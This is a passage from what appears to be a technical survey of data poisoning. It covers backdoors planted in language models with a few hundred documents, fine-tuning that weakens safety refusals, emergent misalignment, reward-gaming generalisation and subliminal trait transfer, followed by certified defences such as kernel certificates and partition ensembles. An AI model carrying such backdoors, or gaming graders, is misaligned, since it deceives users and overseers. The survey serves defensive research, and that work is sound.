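| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Despite the gains, the models also declined more questions they could have answered. But influence estimates clearly helped find examples with more effect than random ones.

Kernel regression suggests why rewriting an example works better than deleting or reweighting it. The effect of deleting or reweighting is proportional to the example's remaining error, which is small once the model has fitted it, while the effect of rewriting is proportional to the change in the label. For an example with a weight of 0.01 and a remaining error of 0.05, deletion moves the prediction by about 0.0005, but flipping the label from −1 to +1 moves it by 0.02, 40 times as much. This is only an analogy for a language model, but it implies that removal experiments can greatly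 understate what an attacker could do with the same examples.

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast for safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, deleting or doubling examples left the safety score between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the original 0.84. Rewriting the most helpful examples to discourage refusal reduced it to 0.42, and rewriting random examples reduced it to 0.63. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the same two kinds of rewriting reduced the score from 0.79 to 0.33 and 0.35, so the choice of examples mattered far less there than the new answers.

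## Poisoning and narrow training in large language models

Luo and colleagues changed language models' behaviour by rewriting 2.5% of their fine-tuning examples. An outsider could hardly control that share of the data in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from vast numbers of web pages. But experiments since 2025 mostly contradict the prediction that pretraining is hard to attack, and harder as datasets grow, because clean data dilute the influence of poison.

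### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset grew with the model. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, and the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each configuration with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

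The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

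The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data, poisoning the largest model would have required over 20 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution. The runs with half and double the data address this, but only over a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The success rate still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

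Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples meant to make a trigger switch its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the attack to work.

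The figure of 250 comes from tests of only three poison counts, on simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it is not a general constant. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned AI agents, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but its attack needed considerably more of them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

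### Why clean data may not dilute a poison

If every clean example weakens every poisoned one, it is surprising that an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned examples. This dilution occurs in very deep ReLU networks, and also under Granziol's law for repeated poisons if the ridge penalty grows with the dataset.

The result is less surprising if little of the clean data affects the model's response to the trigger. Consider a linear text model with one weight per word, trained in a single pass. A document changes only the weights of the words it contains. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, only poisoned documents change its weight, and 250 of them change it by about the same amount whether the dataset has one million documents or twenty million. Clean documents would weaken the backdoor only if they contained the trigger, or if training steadily shrank unused weights. In the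 formula for adding one point, the corresponding condition is that clean data leave r(p, p) largely intact.

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, shares most of its weights across all words, so the comparison is only rough. A harder test is to poison a subject that clean text also covers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on data containing statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

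Graf and colleagues fixed the poisoned share of the data, but their results can also be compared by number of poisoned tokens, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poisoned share of 0.01%, the model with 65 million parameters trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens. At 0.001%, the model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000. The preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points in the small model and 11.1 in the large one. Ten times as much clean text per poisoned token made little difference, though the larger model may also have learned more from each token.

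Later training affected the two kinds of poison differently. After instruction tuning on clean conversations, Graf and colleagues' smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest poison rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors tied to a trigger survived clean post-training, and more strongly in larger models. Clean conversations may affect how a model compares companies but seldom contain an attacker's trigger. This could explain the difference, although the studies also used different models and measures of success.

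### When clean data strengthen a poison

Clean data can even make a poison affect a wider range of inputs. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*, first with language models and then with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They fine-tuned a classifier that had been trained on correct labels, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

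When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the extra data, so the clean images of those digits spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

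Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression. Each poisoned example contains both a task feature, such as a digit from 0 to 4, and a trigger feature. Let t and g be the parts of the attacker's behaviour that the model links to the task and the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean examples of the same task, training minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c)t² + cg²

Here a and c are penalties on using each feature. The task feature is much larger than the trigger, so relying on it costs less, and a is much smaller than c. Solving for g gives

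g = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)]

Clarke and colleagues chose the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give g ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises g to 0.76, because these examples rule out the task as the explanation. Clean data for unrelated tasks don't enter the t² term, so they have no effect.

This is the opposite of screening and more like the faint-trigger attack, which also relies on the clean data. So whether clean data protect a model depends on what they rule out, not only on their quantity.

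### Damage to general quality

Random corruption can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of language models, one on clean data and the other on data in which a share ε of the tokens was corrupt. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

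Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the length of training.

For a smooth loss, theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training on clean data ends at a minimum of the loss, and a small amount of poison shifts that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently smooth loss with a well-defined minimum. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the damage can also include a term proportional to ε. Over a limited range of ε, the sum of the two terms can resemble a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, but Halder and colleagues argue that this does not explain the exponents in their stronger models.

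In their own explanation, they assume that rare clean examples with very large values carry useful information, and that the learning method caps every value at some level τ.

1. A low cut-off discards information from the rare examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). The exponent β is larger when extreme values are rarer.
2. A high cut-off lets each poisoned example pull harder, which causes an error proportional to ετ^γ.
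3. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The combined error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and the damage to its square, so a = 2β/(β + γ).

If the probability of a clean value above u falls as u^(−q), and a poison's effect grows in proportion to τ, then β = q − 1 and γ = 1. For q = 3, the exponent is 4/3. Halder and colleagues also solved a ridge regression model with a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. In that model, the exponent is q/(q + 2), which is 0.6 for q = 3. Their simulations matched both formulas.

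How much cleaning a dataset helps depends heavily on the exponent. Removing 99% of the poison divides the damage by 10,000 if the exponent is 2, by about 460 if it is 4/3, and by only 16 if it is 0.6.

The link to language models is still a hypothesis. Ordinary pretraining does not cap the influence of examples at a level tuned to the amount of poison. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect, because it leaves some directions in the parameters only partly learned. Their theory does describe a real drawback of the bounded-influence methods discussed earlier, since limiting the influence of every example also restricts the most informative clean ones.

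### Emergent misalignment

In all of these attacks, the poisoned examples showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects that are absent from the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so it depended on both the flaws and the context in which the model learned to write them.

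The rates of misaligned answers vary widely and are hard to interpret. Rosser and Lee found a rate of 18.7% after training on risky financial advice, but many other studies report single-digit rates. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, describes training on two harmless datasets of unusual personal preferences. An AI judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, close to the 4.01% that another group reported after training on misaligned code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misaligned answers.

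Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, that misalignment rates depend on the small set of questions, the judge and its thresholds. They found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

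The study most relevant to distance is Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activations on each prompt and measured how far these were from the average activations on the narrow training data. After fine-tuning, they had another model score how harmful the answers were.

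Prompts farther from the training data produced less harmful answers. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These correlations are probably inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Still, the pattern held across many layers, and it disappeared when they instructed unmodified models to act evil.

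The distance between a training example and a prompt depends on format and task as well as topic. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes of format reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and Nayak, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that for a given pair of subjects, the amount of spread follows nearly the same line across model families and sizes.

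Emergent misalignment therefore reaches unrelated subjects, but it weakens with distance in the model's own features. One would expect this from a local kernel acting on learned features. Hayase and Oh proposed the opposite, that influence grows with distance.

### Old bird names and hidden traits

Narrow training can also produce broad changes unrelated to harm. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier study of such weird generalisation, also by a team led by Betley. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona on other subjects. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

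In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data made a poisoning effect much stronger. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests that were preceded by the name Michael and answered with old bird names. The model then showed an old-fashioned persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. Adding general instructions instead of the modern bird-name examples did not cause this increase. The judge that scored the answers was lenient, so the change is more informative than the exact rates.

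The study of old bird names also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers the trigger and the behaviour by generalising instead of memorising a pair from the training data. Clarke and colleagues measured a similar but weaker effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for this, and mixed in ordinary answers under a normal prompt. Under the first prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the ordinary answers were left out of training. Under a similar but unseen prompt, it gave them 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% before fine-tuning.

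In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from training data that show no visible sign of it. For example, a teacher model with the trait writes lists of numbers, and the student acquires the trait when fine-tuned on those lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that unrelated data such as numbers transmit the trait only if the teacher and student share a base model.

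Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 number lists and asked for their favourite animal. The student of a teacher model that favoured wolves named the wolf in up to 97.9% of answers when training and testing used the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompts differed. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small matrices added to a model's fixed weights. It was strongest for matrices of intermediate size and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Clarke and colleagues found transfer when training all of a model's weights, but in most runs it disappeared later in training.

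Clarke and colleagues tested dilution here too. A student trained on 5,000 lists that a German-speaking teacher wrote for a user named Michael never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model wrote for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect, and neither did training on the mixture without names.

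One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher's instructions act like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. The teacher's numbers carry slight traces of this vector, and the student learns a similar one from them.

### A kernel account of subliminal learning

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the empirical NTK to explain a simpler case. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that are not included in its training loss, and these change only because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. A student network with the teacher's starting weights then learns to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise. The student sees no digits or labels during training, yet it classifies digits much better than chance.

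The argument is simplest if both networks take one small step.

1. Training on a digit moves the teacher's weights by Δ, in the direction that lowers its error on that digit.
2. On a noise image, the teacher's and student's extra outputs now differ. For a single extra output with gradient ∇h, the difference is about ∇h·Δ.
3. To copy the teacher, the student moves along ∇h by an amount proportional to ∇h·Δ. The inner product of this movement with Δ is proportional to (∇h·Δ)², which is never negative.
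4. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at right angles to it. To a first approximation, its error on the digit falls or stays the same.

If the starting weights differ, the gradients no longer match and the guarantee does not hold. The experiments confirmed that shared starting weights were necessary and that noise worked better than ordinary images. The theoretical explanation for the second result is that noise activates more of the network's features.

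Noise looks nothing like a digit, so this is a clear case of influence between very different inputs. It requires only that the kernel linking the noise to the digits is not zero, and the kernel does not have to grow with distance. But the proof covers a single step, and over many steps the influence of other training examples can interfere.

### Selective effects

Other experiments found that training text mainly influenced predictions about closely related subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by volunteers who add information about animal welfare to Wikipedia. They paired 36 of the edited sections with other sections of the same articles and used gradients to estimate which sections most influenced Llama 3.1 8B.

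For questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' sections made up 68% of the five highest-ranked results. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%, about chance level. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model on edited and unrelated Wikipedia text and estimated the effect of removing each document. In each of five runs with different random seeds, the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare questions were all edits. For other questions, four to six of the ten were edits.

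These results show that influence depends on the subject, but they are weaker evidence that the edits changed existing language models. The fine-tuning experiments trained a model directly on the edits, in a dataset of only 236 documents. In a further test, training on the edits lowered perplexity on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4, but other writing about animal welfare might have done the same. Brazilek and colleagues did not measure what a chatbot would say to users.

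In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how far a poison spreads within a task and beyond it. They added ten poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 examples of other tasks. Every poisoned answer contained a target, which was either one fixed word or a varying member of a category. Across 12 models, the target appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

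Within the poisoned task, the result depended on the category. When each poisoned answer mentioned its target five times, a fixed year appeared in 64.5% of new answers, while after training on various years, some year from the list appeared in 77.9%. The poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, and 82% of the years in their answers were not in those examples. For famous people, a fixed name succeeded 50.4% of the time, while training on various names succeeded only 12.7% of the time, and most of those successes repeated two or three names from the training data. A category offers more ways to succeed than a single word, which partly explains the higher figure for years but can't explain the low figure for names.

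The models thus generalised much better across years than across names, since years form a compact and regular group. But even with years, the effect rarely spread to other tasks. The training method also mattered. Sun and colleagues' attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights, although they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training.

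### Which results concern kernels

Fine-tuning a language model is sometimes close to kernel regression. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language tasks and found that training often follows a neural tangent kernel (NTK) when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. In principle, researchers could therefore compute the kernel between narrow training examples and unrelated questions, correct for the other training data, and check whether the result predicts emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues compared activations instead, so their distances only resemble a kernel.

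The account of subliminal learning in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* bears directly on neural kernels, but only for small image networks. Clarke and colleagues' formula and Halder and colleagues' solvable model concern ridge regression, which is kernel regression with a linear kernel. They explain how clean data and extreme examples alter a poison's effect, but neither tests how influence changes with distance in a language model. Clarke and colleagues' German experiment failed when they replaced Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, with plain gradient descent. Standard NTK theory describes plain gradient descent, so it may miss what makes subliminal learning work in language models.

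The results on the near-constant poison count, emergent misalignment, the old bird names, the Wikipedia edits and PoisonForge all show a few training examples, or a narrow set of them, changing a model's behaviour on new inputs. This resembles the conjectured effect but does not test the conjecture, because a local kernel acting on learned features could produce the same results, as with the image backdoors.

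## Certificates and defences that limit or spread influence

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit on poisoning can change a prediction. For label flips, the weights in kernel regression lead to a simple proof.

### Counting the flips

Kernel regression classifies a point x by the sign of S, a weighted sum of the training labels, which here are +1 or −1. Suppose S is positive. Flipping label i lowers S by 2aᵢ, where aᵢ = wᵢ(x)yᵢ is that label's contribution, so the predicted class changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker does best by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first.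 Adding up the contributions from largest to smallest until they exceed S/2 therefore gives the minimum number of flips an attacker needs.

For example, suppose 100 training points have a weight of 1 each, and 70 of them have the label +1 and 30 the label −1. Then S = 40, so flipping 20 positive labels produces a tie, and flipping 21 reverses the prediction. If the nearest point outweighs all the others combined, flipping its label is enough, even if all 100 labels agree. If all the labels agree but each point instead has 10% less weight than the next nearer one, seven flips are enough, and adding a million more distant points would not change that.

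Spread influence thus protects a single prediction against label flips, but enough flips can change every prediction in a test set at once. Suppose each of the 100 points is the nearest neighbour of 1% of test inputs. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, 21 flips change 21% of the predictions. Under equal weights, 20 flips change none of them and 21 change them all, because every prediction depends on the same vote.

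A backdoor needs poisoned examples to influence predictions on many inputs. In a local model, a poisoned example affects only nearby inputs, which may partly explain why Hayase and Oh's ten poisons did so poorly against the Laplace kernel. When influence is spread out, a poisoned example can affect predictions everywhere, and the effect can be large if the clean data don't constrain the model in the trigger's direction. Spreading influence perfectly evenly would make each poison's effect tiny, but it would also reduce the classifier to a majority vote of the training labels, as happens in very deep ReLU networks.

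### Certificates for changed features

The first certificates based on the NTK covered changes to training inputs. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert and tested it on graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours.

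QPCert relies on a variant of the link between wide networks and kernels. If a very wide network trains on the hinge loss with a penalty on its last layer's weights, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses its NTK. An SVM predicts the sign of

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

where training chooses each αᵢ between 0 and a fixed cap C. Unlike the weights in kernel regression, the αᵢ generally depend on the labels, so the simple count of flips does not apply.

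The method has three steps:

1. Bound every kernel value. If the attacker can change each coordinate of an input by at most δ, its inner product with an unchanged input x′ moves by at most δ times the sum of the absolute coordinates of x′. The possible shift therefore grows with the size of x′.
2. Write down the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy, and express them as linear constraints with two yes-or-no variables per labelled example.
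3. Use an optimisation program to find the worst output that any kernel values within the bounds could produce. If that output still has the original sign, the prediction is certified.

The certificate can underestimate robustness because it lets each kernel value vary separately, which allows combinations that no real dataset could produce. When Gosch and colleagues compared it with actual attacks, the bounds were tight for small changes and looser for large ones. On a two-class citation graph with ten labelled papers per class, they could certify some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled paper.

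QPCert also covers backdoors in which the attacker makes small changes to both training and test inputs. It does not cover Hayase and Oh's attack, which adds new images with wrong labels, or a single very long poison, since the bounds require a limit on δ.

### Certificates for flipped labels

Label flips don't change the inputs, so the kernel values are known exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning*, used this to remove the approximation. Their method, LabelCert, determines exactly whether a given number of flips can change an infinitely wide network's prediction. They used only 10 to 20 labelled nodes per class because the computation is NP-hard, which means every known method can be very slow in the worst case.

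Even one flipped label had a large effect with these small training sets. On the two-class citation graph, with 20 labels in total, the most robust graph network had 79.1% of test nodes both correctly classified and certified against one flip. An ordinary network that ignored the citations had 22.7%. One possible reason is that averaging features over linked papers makes papers in the same class more alike, so more labels contribute to each prediction.

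LabelCert also measures the difference between attacking one prediction and attacking them all. With four label flips, an attacker who could choose different flips for each test node could change every prediction of every graph network tested. When the attacker had to use the same flips for the whole test set, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same in each network that Sabanayagam and colleagues compared this way. But a single label can also influence many predictions. On a small graph of friendships in a karate club, flipping one label cut one network's accuracy by 50%.

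### A certificate that scales to CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced the computation to little more than sorting a list. They made the SVM's cap C so small that

C × Σⱼ |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1

for every training input xᵢ. The output at a training input can then never exceed 1 in absolute value, so every example keeps pulling on the model with full force. Training sets every αᵢ to C, whatever the labels are, and the prediction becomes the sign of Σ yᵢk(x, xᵢ). The weights no longer depend on the labels, and the method of counting flips gives an exact answer.

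In this setting, as with a very large ridge, a label's influence is its kernel value. Under a homogeneous kernel, longer training inputs would count for more. Spreading influence over distance does not protect a model if it also concentrates influence on a few long inputs. In the 70-to-30 example, if one of the 70 inputs were 50 times as long as the others, its contribution of 50 would exceed half of the new total of 89, so flipping its label alone would change the prediction.

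On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method by Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 flips. The low cap C limits how closely the model can fit the clean data, although the model's accuracy remained competitive.

These results provide little evidence about ReLU networks trained on photographs. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used features from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and fed them into an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. The NTK of such a network is essentially a linear kernel. The certificate also assumes that the attacker has not changed any of the images from which SimCLR learned its features.

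The proof is exact only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The value of ln w/√w is 0.46 for 100 neurons, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million. A certificate holds for the real network only if the worst-case output is farther from zero than the difference between the network's output and the SVM's. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes the same criticism of NTK certificates and offers exact certificates for ordinary training.

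Another approach follows gradient descent on a finite network and computes a range for each parameter that contains every value it could take under the allowed poisonings. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found such bounds much looser than their own on CIFAR-10 because the ranges widen as training continues. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which also certifies gradient-based training, suggests combining its certificates with ensembles.

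### Nearest neighbours as voters

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test input the most common label among its k closest training examples. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that this rule provides a certificate without any modification. Changing, adding or removing one training example can at worst move one vote from the winning label to the runner-up. If the winner has 3,000 votes and the runner-up 1,000, up to 999 such changes cannot alter the prediction.

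The guarantee holds wherever the poison lies and however long it is. A very long poison can control a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on every input with a matching trigger, but with k = 5,000 it has only one vote in 5,000. The same count works for backdoors if the votes are those for the test input with its trigger. Jia and colleagues found similar certified accuracy for both kinds of attack because their trigger, a white square, did not change a clean classifier's predictions.

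The value of k determines how widely influence is spread. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller k gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned points grew. Their default k of 5,000 is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the classifier was far from local.

Jia and colleagues also tested a version in which every training example within a fixed radius of the test image votes. For MNIST digits with 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data. Both nearest-neighbour rules need distances that reflect the content of the images. When they took features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43 points. This assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP's training data.

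### Partition ensembles

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the same voting idea to neural networks. A fixed formula, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each training example to one of many separate groups. The developer trains one network per group and takes the most common prediction. Because an example's group depends only on the example itself, inserting a poisoned example does not change the groups of the others. The poisoned example therefore affects only one network, though it can corrupt that network completely.

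If 150 of 250 networks vote for the winning class and 60 for the runner-up, an attacker must corrupt at least 45 networks to produce a tie. The guarantee does not depend on the networks' kernels or how far a poison's influence reaches within its own network. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool the clean ensemble (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

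Levine and Feizi certified the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Against label flips alone, they certified at least half of the predictions against more than 600 flips on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. The label-flip numbers are higher because each network can learn features from all the images and needs only the labels from its own group.

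The drawback is that each network learns from very little data. To match the accuracy of their nearest-neighbour classifiers, Jia and colleagues divided MNIST into 2,500 groups and CIFAR-10 into 500, leaving about 24 digits or 100 photographs per network. Levine and Feizi's MNIST ensemble for defending against label flips was over 93% accurate, but ordinary networks exceed 99%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes better use of the data by assigning each example to several networks in a structured way.

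### When splitting the data helps

Whether an ensemble is safer than a single model depends on how far influence already spreads in the single model. Suppose 1,000 examples vote 700 to 300 for a class, and they are divided into ten groups, one per model, each with the same 70-to-30 split. An attacker must reverse six of the ten models to change the ensemble's majority vote.

| Weights within a model | Flips needed, one model | Flips needed, ten models |
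|---|---|---|
| All equal | 201 | 126 |
| One example outweighs the rest | 1 | 6 |

Splitting the data into groups helps when one example can dominate a model, because several examples then have to share the decision. It makes things worse when influence is already spread out, because the attacker can ignore four of the groups.

The usual certificate for an ensemble assumes that one flip always reverses a model's prediction, as in the second row of the table, so it would guarantee only five flips in both cases. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many flips each model could withstand and combined the results. For wide networks trained as kernel regression on the CIFAR-10 features with a ridge of 100, the ensemble withstood a median of 219 flips with ten groups but only 173 with 1,000. With a ridge of 0.01, the median instead rose almost in proportion to the number of groups.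 This fits the table, since a small ridge leaves each model more sensitive to a few labels.

A single model can do better than an ensemble if it is regularised enough. In a test of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, one kernel regression model trained on all the data kept nearly 80% certified accuracy at a number of flips that reduced the best ensemble's certified accuracy to zero.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-complete in general, even for linear classifiers, and uses a partition-based method to find a lower bound on the attack's size.

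### How much poison any defence can tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence, whatever model it uses, can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N.

To see why, suppose two tasks require different answers for some input but differ in only a share δ of their data. A learner needs about 1/δ examples before it is likely to see any difference, so n is about 1/δ. An attacker who alters a share δ of the N training examples can make one task look exactly like the other, which takes about δN = N/n poisons.

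Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in several simple cases. In one, the learner can already tell which inputs belong together and only has to label k groups, so the limit is about N/k. In another, the learner must memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the limit is about N/m. Influence can therefore spread safely only as far as examples share information. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with 50,000 training examples could tolerate about 5,000 poisons with ten groups, but only about five with 10,000 unrelated inputs.

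If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles come within a constant factor of the limit when their networks use data as efficiently as possible, so improving data efficiency should improve robustness. Wang and colleagues used better data augmentation to double the certified robustness of a CIFAR-10 ensemble and triple that of a traffic-sign ensemble, with no loss of accuracy. The limit grows with the dataset, but Souly and colleagues' attacks on language models needed nearly the same number of poisons whatever the dataset's size. Ordinary training may therefore fall far short of what a defence could achieve.

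### Penalising steep responses

A faint trigger works only if a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Granziol therefore adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to κ/2 times the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

For Gaussian kernel regression, the penalty works like a filter on patterns in the data. Without it, a pattern of frequency ω is multiplied by q/(q + λ), where q is the pattern's strength in the kernel. With the penalty, the factor becomes q/(q + λ + κω²), which suppresses rapid variation most. For q = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.91 to 0.48 when κω² = 1, and to 0.09 when κω² = 10. Granziol shows that this is like lengthening the kernel's bandwidth, which makes the kernel less local. With a linear kernel, the penalty only increases the ridge.

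Granziol also proves that the penalised model fits its training labels less closely. Fitting fine detail in clean data requires a steep function, just as fitting a contradictory poison does.

Granziol tested the penalty together with random crops and flips on a 110-layer image network, with 2% of the training images poisoned. The table gives the results after 90 and 450 passes through the data.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
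|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

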